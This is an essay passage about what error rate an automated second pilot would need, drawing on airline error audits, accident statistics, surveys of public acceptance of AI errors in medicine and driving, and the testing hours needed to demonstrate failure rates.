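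The two crews are not equally safe on a bad day. Suppose a storm or an equipment failure keeps the pilot busy, and the pilot in either cockpit catches nine fewer errors in every 100. The crew with the worse machine then lets through one error every 1,000 hours, ten times its usual rate, while the crew with the better machine lets through one about every 5,300 hours, not quite twice its usual rate. The crew with the worse machine has depended on the pilot's spare attention, and if an error does get through, the pilot may be blamed for missing it.

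A defender of the whole-crew standard can reply that a proper measurement would include difficult flights. If assessors knew how each crew performed in every kind of weather and failure, weighted by how often each occurs, the worse machine would score worse. In practice, most flights are uneventful, so a crew can build up an excellent record before anyone learns what happens when the pilot is overloaded. Results also varied between crews in the A350 trials, so an average could look acceptable while some pilots were close to their limit.

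The objection is a good reason to add requirements to the whole-crew test, but not to abandon it. A regulator could limit how often the pilot has to correct the machine, and test the crew with a pilot who is tired, distracted or busy with another failure. It could also set a minimum standard for the machine alone in any task where the pilot might be unable to help. For most cross-checks, that minimum could be well below a human pilot's performance, as it is for Machine B. It would have to be much higher for holding the aircraft steady after the lone pilot collapses, because no one else can fly the aircraft until the resting pilot wakes and reaches the controls.

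## What human crews get wrong and what they put right

A regulator can't set a machine's pass mark above or below human performance without knowing what that performance is. The parity standard requires a figure for one pilot, and the whole-crew standard requires one for two pilots working together. Airlines have collected a lot of data on errors during ordinary flights, but little of it provides either figure.

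### Errors on ordinary flights

The best evidence comes from Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA), in which an observer rides in the cockpit on scheduled flights and records what goes wrong and how the crew respond. Researchers at the University of Texas began developing the method with Delta Air Lines in 1994. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) explains that airlines had to guarantee confidentiality, because crews who fear for their jobs put on an "angel performance" for the observer. Observers train for five days and make at least two practice observations. Analysts and airline staff then check the observers' records against the airline's procedures.

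Merritt and Klinect pooled 25 of these audits, carried out between 2002 and 2006:

| What observers recorded | Result |
|---|---|
| Flights observed | 4,532 |
| Flights with at least one crew error | About 80% |
| Crew errors | 13,675, or about 3 per flight |
| Errors the crew didn't notice or didn't act on | About 45% |
| Errors that led to another error or to an undesired aircraft state | About 25% |
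| Flights with an undesired aircraft state | About a third |

An undesired aircraft state is a position, speed or configuration that results from a crew error and clearly reduces safety margins. Examples include a wrong anti-ice setting in icing conditions and an aircraft heading for the wrong runway.

The table shows that crews acted on 55 per cent of their recorded errors. They noticed more than that, because the other 45 per cent includes errors that pilots saw and chose to leave alone, perhaps because they seemed harmless. Only 25 errors in 100 had any consequence, so at least 20 in 100 caused no trouble even though the crew did nothing about them. About half of all the errors were procedural, such as leaving out a callout. The table doesn't include errors that both the crew and the observer missed.

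The observers' form records who made each error and who noticed it, which could show how much the second pilot contributes. But Merritt and Klinect's averages don't separate errors that pilots caught themselves from those a colleague caught.

These errors also rarely lead to accidents. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), puts the chance of a fatal accident on a passenger jet flight at 2 in 10 million. If a third of flights enter an undesired state, there are roughly 1.7 million such flights for every fatal accident. A machine that halved recorded errors might therefore prevent half of the accidents or almost none of them.

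Unstable approaches show how hard it is to tell which errors matter. In an unstable approach, the aircraft nears the runway too fast, too high or otherwise outside set limits, and the crew is supposed to abandon the landing and go around. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, by a group of American regulators, industry experts and researchers, used LOSA data from 9,155 flights to examine what crews actually do. Of the unstable approaches, 87 per cent ended in a normal landing and 10 per cent in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, such as touching down slightly long. Crews went around in only 3 per cent of cases, and 98 per cent of those go-arounds also exceeded a limit. A machine that always went around would follow the rules better than nearly every crew, but these figures can't show whether it would be safer.

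Error rates also vary widely. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that one airline's first audit found errors on 94 per cent of flights, with as many as 20 on a single flight. It also reports that crews who never deliberately broke a procedure averaged 2.1 unintentional errors per flight, compared with 3.9 on flights where someone had. Continental Airlines reported 70 per cent fewer unstable approaches in its 2000 audit than in its 1996 one. An industry average combines all these crews, so a machine could beat it and still do worse than the pilots at a well-run airline.

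### Estimating an error rate for one task

Nuclear engineers faced a similar shortage of data and developed human reliability analysis. They break a job into steps, assign each step a basic probability of error, adjust it for conditions such as stress or a confusing display, and work out how often a colleague would fail to catch the error.

One of the main methods is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the American nuclear regulator includes these values:

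| Error | Estimate | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping an item on a long checklist while ticking items off | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.009 |
| Skipping an item on a long list without ticking items off | 0.01 | 0.003 to 0.03 |
| Failing to notice a colleague's error in a routine check with written materials | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 |

To estimate how often a skipped item gets past both people, an analyst multiplies the first value by the last:

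0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000.

The uncertainties in the two estimates also multiply. If they are independent, the plausible range for the result runs from about 4 in 100,000 to 2 in 1,000. A crew that included a machine and let through 3 errors in 10,000 could therefore be about seven times worse than the human pair or seven times better.

These values describe nuclear control rooms and rely heavily on expert judgement. Newer methods still depend on it, and *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists that dependence and scarce data among the field's main limitations. Human reliability analysis can help designers find the weakest step in a procedure, but a regulator who took a pass mark from it would mostly be testing the machine against an expert's rough estimate of human error.

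### The accidents that pilots cause

Supporters of automation often point out that pilots cause most accidents. Until the mid-2000s, Boeing's annual accident statistics listed a primary cause for airliner accidents, and in most years that cause was the flight crew in 55 to 80 per cent of cases. The FAA's *Risk Management Handbook* gives a figure of about 85 per cent, but that covers all of aviation, including private flying.

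The choice of a primary cause partly determines the result. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study sponsored by the FAA, point out that investigators who work backwards from a crash tend to blame the pilots because they were the last people who could have prevented it. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State, made the same point more bluntly in a 2026 talk: "Pilots are involved in 100% of accidents. They're there." (JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *PSU Aeronautical Professor points the ODYSSEY to an AI system* reproduces an account of the talk.)

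Many of the errors were also easy to make. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NASA researchers who studied a group of airline accidents concluded that almost any experienced pilot with the same information would have been vulnerable to similar errors. A machine might have avoided them, but we can't assume it would have.

More fundamentally, accident records leave out the accidents that pilots prevent. Imagine 10 million flights with 1,000 equipment failures, each of which would cause a crash if nobody intervened. The pilots prevent a crash in 990 of these cases and fail in the other 10. They also cause 20 crashes through their own errors. The record shows 30 crashes, two-thirds of them due to pilot error, but not the 990 that the pilots prevented.

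A machine that replaced the pilots might make no errors of its own but handle only 95 per cent of the equipment failures. The 20 crashes due to pilot error would then disappear, but the total would rise from 30 to 50. The machine would have to handle 97 per cent of the failures to match the pilots, and nobody could work that out from the accident record.

Holbrook and colleagues compare the study of accidents to a problem the statistician Abraham Wald solved in the Second World War. Military planners wanted to put armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes. Wald told them to protect the places without holes, because aircraft hit there hadn't come back. Accident investigators have the opposite gap in their evidence, because they study flights that failed and rarely look at those that succeeded.

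Pilot error still matters. The PARC/CAST group found errors in manual flying in more than 60 per cent of the 26 accident reports it reviewed. It chose those accidents because they involved the systems that control an aircraft's flight path, so the percentage doesn't apply to accidents in general. A machine that prevented such errors could still save lives, provided it didn't also remove the pilots' ability to rescue a flight.

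### The accidents that pilots prevent

Pilots' organisations answer the pilot-error statistic by citing how often pilots manage malfunctions. ALPA states in its 2024 white paper that pilots intervene to do this on 20 per cent of normal flights. Holbrook and colleagues give the same figure and attribute it to the PARC/CAST group, whose evidence included the LOSA flights.

The 20 per cent figure is a plausible estimate of how often pilots have to deal with faulty equipment. In Merritt and Klinect's audits, problems with the aircraft made up about 13 per cent of the 19,053 difficulties that crews faced from outside, or roughly one aircraft problem for every two flights. That category is broader, since it includes known defects with which an aircraft may legally fly. But the PARC/CAST group defines a malfunction as equipment that fails to work or works improperly, so its 20 per cent can also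 include minor faults as well as engine failures, and it doesn't show how often pilots prevent a crash.

ALPA goes further and estimates that 99.9994 per cent of the malfunctions that pilots address end without an accident. It credits teams of at least two pilots with about 50 million such outcomes. ALPA doesn't explain in the foreword how it calculated these numbers, but they are consistent with each other. Fifty million is 20 per cent of 250 million flights, and 0.0006 per cent of 50 million is 300 accidents. The 50 million therefore looks like an extrapolation from the observed flights, not a count of rescues.

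The percentage would measure the pilots' skill only if every malfunction would have caused an accident without them. Most probably wouldn't have. The result depends on how many were truly dangerous, which nobody has measured:

| Malfunctions that would cause an accident without the pilots | Number among 50 million | Accidents that happened | Share the pilots prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 99.94% |
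| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 300 | 94% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 500 | 300 | 40% |

All three rows are consistent with ALPA's figure. A machine would need to be extraordinarily good to replace the pilots in the first row, while a fairly modest one might do better than those in the last. The figure also can't show what the second pilot adds, because ALPA gives no comparison with single-pilot flights.

Holbrook and colleagues looked for better evidence of what pilots do well. They interviewed airline pilots and tower controllers about how they handle everyday disruptions, then searched flight recordings for signs of the same behaviour. In one recording, the crew changed the selected speed early enough to avoid being too fast at 1,000 feet. An observer looking for errors might have recorded nothing, because the crew acted before anything went wrong. Pilots rarely report such actions because they regard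 them as part of the job.

Assessors can't always tell good judgement from error in the recordings. Holbrook and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4 per cent stayed within the limits of the published arrival route and its altitudes. Some crews may have strayed by mistake and others to avoid a storm. Counting every deviation as an error would make human crews look much worse than they are and set too low a standard for the machine.

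Sarter and colleagues instead examined 14 accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. One was Air Transat flight 236, which ran out of fuel over the Atlantic in 2001 and glided to a safe landing in the Azores. These cases show what skilled crews can do, but they don't show how often crews succeed, because the researchers chose them for their outcomes. Sarter and colleagues concluded that researchers still need data on how crews adapt in daily operations and on how well flights with smaller crews perform.

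### Deciding crew size on thin data

The FAA had to choose a crew size for older Citation jets without a good baseline, and in September 2026 it withdrew their single-pilot exemptions. It had granted the first exemption in 1984, arguing that no data specifically showed flights with one pilot in similar Citations to be less safe than flights with two in these models. It also hoped that the exemption would provide data for future rules.

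Four decades later, the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gave several reasons for ending the practice. A review that began in 2024 had found incomplete records, training in the wrong kind of device and falsified pilot checks. Thirteen of 14 training providers in one category had lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. The providers also did not stay in contact with the pilots they had trained, so a pilot might not know that an exemption had ended.

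The FAA also compared accident rates over 18 years and found that the older Citations flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of Citation models designed to allow a single pilot. But it calculated the rate per aircraft, not per hour flown. If each older jet flew twice as many hours, the two groups would have about the same hourly accident rate. The FAA also had to make assumptions, which it described as conservative, about how many pilots were on board.

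Even a reliable ratio wouldn't have shown the value of a second pilot, because both groups of aircraft had only one. The difference could have come from older equipment or poor training. A better test would compare the same older models flown with one pilot and with two, after adjusting for hours, weather and the pilots' experience.

The number of accidents matters as well. If two equally safe fleets of the same size had 12 accidents between them, chance alone would give a particular fleet eight or more about one time in five. A split of 80 to 40 would be much harder to attribute to chance. Ryan (2026), in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, reports that the owners' group Citation Jet Pilots filed freedom-of-information requests for the data behind the FAA's review. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) objected that the agency had acted without directly notifying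 affected operators.

The FAA also cited two recent accidents, one that killed six people near San Diego in May 2025 and another that killed seven at Statesville, North Carolina, that December. Investigators hadn't determined the probable cause of either when the FAA published its decision. The San Diego pilot had received an improper check six months before the accident, which supports the agency's concern about training but doesn't show that a second pilot would have prevented the crash.

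The falsified checks and poor oversight were good reasons to end the exemptions, whatever the true accident rate. The data were much weaker evidence on whether a properly trained pilot could fly these jets safely alone. In October, an NBAA official told the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, that "compelling data" might support a return to single-pilot flying with some training and an approved modification to the aircraft. Daleo reports that Bedford supported exploring alternatives. The regulator and the industry both appealed to data, but neither had offered a direct comparison of one pilot with two in the same aircraft.

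### How to measure one baseline

A regulator could begin with a single task, such as catching a wrong altitude setting. Assessors would need to count how many altitude instructions crews receive and how many they set incorrectly, including errors the crews correct within seconds. For each error, assessors would record who noticed it, how long that took and whether the aircraft left its assigned altitude. An error that a controller catches shouldn't count as one that the crew caught.

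Much of this could happen automatically. Many airliners already transmit the altitude selected in the cockpit to air traffic control, and a computer could compare it with a recording of the controller's instruction. Observers would still have to identify which pilot noticed the error. They should also count the times when a pilot wrongly challenges a correct setting, because otherwise there would be no human figure to compare with a machine's false alarms.

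Small audits would not measure precisely how often crews fail to correct wrong altitude settings. Suppose crews receive ten altitude instructions per flight and set 1 in 1,000 incorrectly. An audit of 4,532 flights would find about 45 wrong settings. If crews failed to correct 5 of them, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 5 to 24 per cent. Automatic records from a million flights would contain about 10,000 wrong settings, enough to measure a 10 per cent failure rate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

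Finally, assessors would need to find out how much the second pilot contributes. They could give the same wrong settings in a simulator to one pilot alone, to two pilots, and to one pilot with the machine. Some of the crews should be tired or overloaded. The second pilot's performance would be the baseline for parity, and the errors that got past both pilots would be the baseline for the whole crew.

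Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they may be unusually alert. Assessors should therefore compare the two-pilot results in routine conditions with the records from real flights. If crews catch 98 per cent of wrong settings in the simulator but only 90 per cent in the air, they miss wrong settings five times as often in real flights, and a machine that matched their real-flight performance could fail the test.

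## Whether people accept a machine that errs as often as a colleague

Passengers might refuse to fly with a machine even if a regulator has approved it and knows that it misses wrong altitude settings no more often than a human second pilot. Researchers have studied this kind of refusal in medicine and driving by telling people how often humans err and asking how many errors they would allow a machine. Most people allow the machine fewer. They are less strict when they have to choose between whole services, and many use AI that makes more errors than they say they would allow.

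### The limits people set

For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public in Sweden. Replies came from 45 per cent of the physicians and 31 per cent of the public. The questionnaire described three tasks: sorting patients with chest pain, sorting patients with sore throats, and spotting a heart attack on an ECG. It gave the human success rate for each, and respondents stated how many cases an AI could miss or refer needlessly. These are the results for chest pain, where the human was a triage nurse:

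| | Nurse | Physicians' limit for AI | Public's limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught, out of 100 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Needless referrals, out of 100 patients who didn't need one | 66 | 50 | 50 |

The other two tasks produced a similar pattern. The public's figure of 100 is presumably a median, since an average of 100 would mean nobody allowed a single miss.

Catching every emergency is easy if needless referrals don't matter. "Just make it say that everyone is sick", Rasmus Arvidsson remarks in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*. The public's demand is hard to meet because people also wanted fewer needless referrals.

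A hypothetical AI catches 90 emergencies in 100 and needlessly refers 60 patients in 100. Among 1,000 patients with chest pain, including 100 emergencies, it would miss 6 fewer emergencies than the nurse and make 54 fewer needless referrals. It would easily meet the parity standard but fail to meet both groups' limits.

A smaller poll came from a Copenhagen hospital that had started using AI to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. A local expert thought the AI got the very first patient wrong, and the team were surprised at how sceptical they became. In February 2022 they asked colleagues at a morning conference what error rate they would accept on this task from humans, and then from AI. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report that 44 staff would accept an average of 11.3 per cent from people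 and 6.8 per cent from AI.

In earlier tests against expert readings, the AI was wrong 13 per cent of the time and human readers 10 to 14 per cent. The AI was therefore about as accurate as its human colleagues, but its error rate was nearly double what the staff would allow it. Some of the human readers also made more errors than the staff would allow from humans.

The poll is weak evidence for the exact size of the gap. Secretaries and administrators voted alongside radiologists, and everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their answer about AI. Lenskjold and colleagues also excluded one person who would have accepted an error rate of 30 per cent from humans and 80 per cent from AI. Including that person narrows the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

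Specialists in other fields also hold AI to a high standard. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) collected answers in 2019 from 632 eye specialists, dermatologists, radiologists and radiation oncologists in Australia and New Zealand. Sixty-four per cent wanted AI to be better than the average specialist if it was used for disease screening, and 80 per cent wanted this if it was used to support a specialist's own diagnosis. Between 5 and 20 per cent of each profession replied, so people with strong opinions about AI may be overrepresented.

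A specialist can catch the AI's errors but has little use for advice that is worse than their own judgement, whereas screening can reach patients who would otherwise see no specialist. This may explain why more is demanded of the AI when it assists a specialist. A later survey of 122 Australian dermatologists fits this explanation. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025), 52 per cent wanted AI to be at least as good as the best dermatologist when it supported a dermatologist's diagnosis, but only 38 per cent wanted this when it helped non-specialists screen for melanoma.

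The dermatologists could only rate AI against the best, average or worst of their profession. They had no way to say whether they would accept a less accurate AI that made different mistakes from theirs, which matters most under the whole-crew standard.

### Choosing between whole services

Naming a strict limit costs a survey respondent nothing. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, made by AI, used a method that forces people to give something up. They asked readers of a British eye charity's newsletter to rank 13 ways of having their retinal scans assessed. The options differed in who read the scan first, how often the result was wrong, how long it took, and whether anyone checked it. From the rankings, the researchers calculated how much each feature mattered and a score for each option, with higher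 scores for the more popular ones:

| Feature | Share of importance | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 34% | 5%: +0.86; 10%: +0.07; 20%: −0.93 |
| Second reader | 34% | Human: +0.90; AI: +0.74; none: −1.65 |
| Waiting time | 21% | One day: +0.20; two days: +0.10; four days: −0.30 |
| First reader | 11% | Human: +0.01; AI: −0.01 |

Patients on average barely cared whether a human or an AI read the scan first. Having a human first reader was worth 0.024 points, while cutting the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent was worth 0.79, so they would have accepted an AI instead if it cut the error rate by about 0.15 percentage points. They cared much more about having a second reader, and they welcomed an AI in that role almost as much as a person.

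This seems to support the parity standard, at least among these patients, but the calculation assumed that each feature matters independently, so it couldn't show whether a 10 per cent error rate bothers people more when the errors come from an AI. Respondents in Sweden and Copenhagen did treat human and AI errors differently. The first reader's 11 per cent share of importance also suggests that some patients preferred a human and others an AI, with their preferences cancelling out, although inconsistent rankings could produce the same result.

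Only 181 of the 374 people who started the survey finished it, and they had chosen to take part. Their written comments were also more cautious than their rankings. One of the most common comments was that AI should assist while a human makes the final decision.

*Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar mixture of strict expectations and practical acceptance in interviews with 16 women at a Stockholm breast-screening clinic. The clinic was testing AI on its patients' scans at the time. The women were far more forgiving of a radiologist who missed a cancer than of an AI that did, because they felt that people naturally make mistakes. Most thought medical technology should make none. Two worried that an AI would repeat its mistakes systematically, while one radiologist's bad day would affect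 only a few patients, which is the common-cause argument for demanding more of machines.

Yet the women said they wouldn't opt out of screening that used AI. All of them found it acceptable as long as one radiologist also took part in the first reading.

Sweden normally has two radiologists read each scan, so this would amount to replacing one member of a crew of two. The clinic tested that replacement in a trial of 55,581 women. One radiologist and the AI found more cancers than two radiologists did, and called back fewer women for further tests. Aviation has no comparable measurement of two pilots against one pilot and a machine, and the radiologists had a safeguard that a lone pilot would lack, because at least two of them discussed every scan that any reader had flagged.

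### Why people forgive a colleague sooner

One explanation is that people expect machines, but not colleagues, to be perfect, so a machine's mistake does more damage to trust. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found that people new to an automated aid tend to believe it will outperform them, even after hearing that it is imperfect. Psychologists call this the perfect automation schema. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* divides it into high expectations and all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works or is broken.

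The Stockholm interviews fit this explanation well, but Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent studies have contradicted it.

Watching a machine fail also affects whether people accept it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well MBA students had done, using details from their applications. Some participants first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model alongside the true results. Others saw how their own forecasts had turned out, or saw both, or neither. Participants then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

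People who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. People who had seen only their own mistakes lost little confidence in themselves. Across five experiments, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the human, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. In the first experiment, the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own forecasts. This reluctance persisted when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so vanity can't fully explain it.

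These experiments don't show that one error destroys trust, because participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts, and the MBA model was off by about 23 percentile places on average. A pilot might fly for years beside a good automated crew member before seeing it make a serious mistake, and those years could make the pilot either more forgiving of the mistake or more shocked by it.

People also overrate their own driving. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* explains that if nearly everyone believes they drive better than average, almost nobody will want a car that is only slightly better than average. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) tested this idea in three studies with 4,566 Americans. In the first, the typical respondent thought that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving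 car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The more highly people rated their own driving, the more safety they demanded.

The third study cast doubt on whether overconfidence causes the demand. Shariff and colleagues told half the participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their rating of their own driving by about 12 percentile points and demanded less of human taxi drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't measurably change.

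Participants in that study wanted a self-driving taxi to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, on average, but they also wanted a human taxi driver to be safer than 68 per cent. Much of the demand for an above-average driver therefore isn't specific to machines. Human drivers can't all meet that demand, and neither can pilots.

Overconfidence is an even weaker explanation for airline passengers, since few of them think they could fly the aircraft better. It may matter more among pilots, who would compare the machine with themselves.

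Shariff and colleagues also discuss people's dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect them. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people chose a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of not working over one with a 1 per cent chance of not working and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm. Passengers might feel the same way about a safety system that occasionally causes the accident it was supposed to prevent.

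### When people trust AI too much

Several recent experiments found little or no bias against machines. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew diagrams and got 10, 30 or 50 per cent of them wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively.

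If participants had expected the tool to do as well for them as it had in the demonstration, an attempt with it would have been worth 45 cents on average at the lowest error rate and 25 cents at the highest. They bid 18 cents less than that for the most accurate tool and only 4 cents less for the least accurate. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could. Still, their bids fell rather little when errors increased fivefold. They also didn't bid significantly less when the tool had failed on easy diagrams instead of hard ones, although people cite such strange errors as a reason to hold machines to stricter standards.

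Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found the opposite of aversion. Participants answered difficult reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser and then answered again. In one experiment, they followed an AI adviser 83 per cent of the time and a human one 65 per cent.

In other experiments, a reliable AI always argued for the right answer and an unreliable one always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable AI 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Participants without that feedback followed the unreliable AI 48 per cent of the time, no less often than the reliable one.

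The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test did no better than a coin toss, so participants had little knowledge to help them resist bad advice. Trained pilots have much more, but they too may seldom find out whether a machine's advice was correct.

*The guarded engagement loop* (2026) describes reactions to algorithmic error as more variable and dependent on context than the early studies implied, which is a fair reading of the evidence. The older experiments used statistical models that produced numbers, and people may respond differently to an AI that can argue for its answers.

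### What people do once a machine is in use

Many people use AI before it meets the standard they say they want. Of the 122 Australian dermatologists, 53 had used AI for clinical purposes, most of them only rarely. Ten rated its accuracy in supporting skin cancer diagnosis as good, and none rated it excellent. The University of Gothenburg reports that just over seven in ten of the physicians in Sweden had tried AI chat tools, though few used them in clinical decisions. Trying a tool shows much less acceptance than depending on it, because a doctor who is only trying it can ignore a bad answer.

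Riding in a self-driving taxi requires more commitment, and Waymo's millions of driverless miles suggest that many people are willing to do it. But Waymo has so few injury crashes that it may already provide the large safety margin that respondents demanded, so its passengers' willingness to ride doesn't show that they would accept a car that was only as safe as a human driver.

Professionals may disregard a machine's advice even when it is right. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports that doctors examining images of the oesophagus disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16 per cent of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to follow the AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point rejected correct advice from an algorithm 44 per cent of the time, and the general public rejected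 it 45 per cent of the time.

Some of the reluctance to accept a machine's advice may be ordinary stubbornness rather than distrust of machines, since people also ignore good advice from other people. In a 2025 experiment reported in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human, but they agreed with it just as often. That delay could matter in a cockpit if the pilot has only seconds to respond.

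The participants in these studies were patients, clinicians, drivers, students, cadets and members of the public. None of them was judging an automated crew member, so their answers may not match what pilots or airline passengers would accept. Passengers rarely see how a crew works, and might judge a one-pilot flight mainly by the airline's reputation or the last accident in the news.

### Should public acceptance set the standard?

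Passengers have a good claim to a say in the standard, because they bear the risk and can't inspect the machine themselves. Their demands may also reflect concerns that an error count leaves out, such as the fear of systematic failure that two of the Swedish women expressed. Public acceptance also matters because a machine can't protect people if nobody will use it. Sunstein and Gaffe (2025) warn in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that officials who want to use algorithms may face serious public resistance. If a regulator approves a machine against the public's wishes, one accident could turn people against better machines as well.

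But what people say is hard to turn into a pass mark. The Swedish public wanted an AI that caught every emergency, while the British patients would have given up a human reader for a tiny improvement in accuracy. A regulator who adopted the Swedish limit would reject the hypothetical AI that catches 90 emergencies in 100 and leave patients with a nurse who catches 84. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* acknowledges that even modestly accurate AI could help by easing workloads and widening access to care.

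A standard based on public acceptance can also be too lax. People who received no feedback followed an always-wrong AI nearly half the time. If public trust decided which machines were safe enough, regulators might approve a dangerous machine because it was persuasive and reject a reliable one that seemed clumsy.

It makes more sense for acceptance to influence how quickly and under what conditions a machine is introduced. Airlines could publish the machine's errors alongside the crew's while both pilots are still aboard, and few lives would then be lost by waiting for passengers to gain confidence. Hospitals have a harder choice because, where specialists are scarce, patients may go without a diagnosis while the public decides whether to accept the machine.

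The public should still have a say in how regulators weigh one kind of error against another. The women in Stockholm preferred more false alarms to a missed cancer, and they could not have made that choice from accuracy data alone. Airline passengers could likewise say how many needless diversions they would accept to avoid one serious accident.

Pilots' acceptance has a more direct effect, because a warning prevents nothing if the pilot ignores it. If pilots disregarded correct warnings as often as the doctors in the endoscopy study did, the loss in performance would show up in a test of the whole crew but not in a test of the machine alone.

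## How much proof each standard demands

The manufacturer has to show that its machine meets whichever standard the regulator chooses, and this is far easier for some standards than for others. Twenty-nine safe emergency landings in a row would be fairly good evidence that a system lands safely at least nine times in ten. But a thousand airliners would have to fly for a thousand years to show by testing alone that a machine meets the limit for catastrophic failures.

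### What a clean record proves

Suppose a machine fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, and a failure is no more or less likely because of what happened earlier. The probability that it gets through n hours without failing is

e^(−rn).

If the rate is high, a long clean record would be a surprise. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with one, set this probability to 5 per cent:

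e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

After n hours without a failure, an assessor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n per hour. This means that a machine with a higher failure rate would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of running that long without a failure. It doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this machine's rate is within the limit, because that probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

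A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 3 million hours a year. These are the clean records it would need:

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million per hour | 3 million | 1 year |
| 1 in 10 million per hour | 30 million | 10 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

The bottom row shows the certification limit for a catastrophic failure condition, so it is roughly what the ideal standard would require if testing were the only evidence. A single failure during the test would extend it to about 1,600 years. A machine that only just met the limit would have a 5 per cent chance of completing the 3 billion hours without failing, so the manufacturer would need a machine much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing.

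Lower standards are practical to prove. The figure of 29 emergency landings comes from the same reasoning, because a system that succeeds nine times in ten has slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of 29 successes in a row. To show that it matches a second pilot who lands safely 999 times in 1,000, the system would need about 3,000 successful landings in a row. Even that is practical, because manufacturers can stage such landings.

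### Why parity is easier to prove for a much better machine

If a human crew lets through one serious error every 10,000 hours (an invented rate), 30,000 hours without such an error would be enough to show that a machine is no worse. But most machines will make some errors, so a fair test has to allow a few and run for longer. How much longer depends on how much better the machine is than the crew. In each row below, a machine worse than the crew has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the machine described has at least about an 80 per cent chance.

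| Machine's true error rate | Hours of testing | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% lower than the crew's | 47,000 | 1 |
| 50% lower | 194,000 | 12 |
| 10% lower | 6 million | About 560 |

Testing the best of these machines would take 16 airliners one year, while testing the one that is barely better than people would take all 1,000 airliners two years. A machine exactly as good as the crew would pass only about one time in 20, however long the test. A regulator who requires this kind of proof of parity therefore requires a machine better than people, by a margin that depends on how much testing the manufacturer can afford.

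The regulator could soften this by accepting proof that the machine is at most 20 per cent worse than the crew. A machine equal to the crew could then pass with a little under 2 million hours of testing, but some machines slightly worse than the crew would pass too.

All these figures are calculated as if the human error rate were known exactly. In the earlier audit example, crews failed to correct 5 of 45 wrong altitude settings, but their true failure rate could have been anywhere from 5 to 24 per cent. A cautious assessor would have to hold the machine to 5 per cent, less than half the rate the audit measured. Poor data on human crews can therefore turn a parity standard into a stricter one without anyone deciding to make it stricter.

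The whole-crew standard is harder to prove if assessors count accidents. With 2 fatal accidents in every 10 million flights, a crew that included the machine would have to complete 15 million flights without a fatal accident. The fleet of 1,000, at two flights a day each, would take about 20 years. Assessors could instead count uncaught errors, which are far more common, but fewer errors don't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

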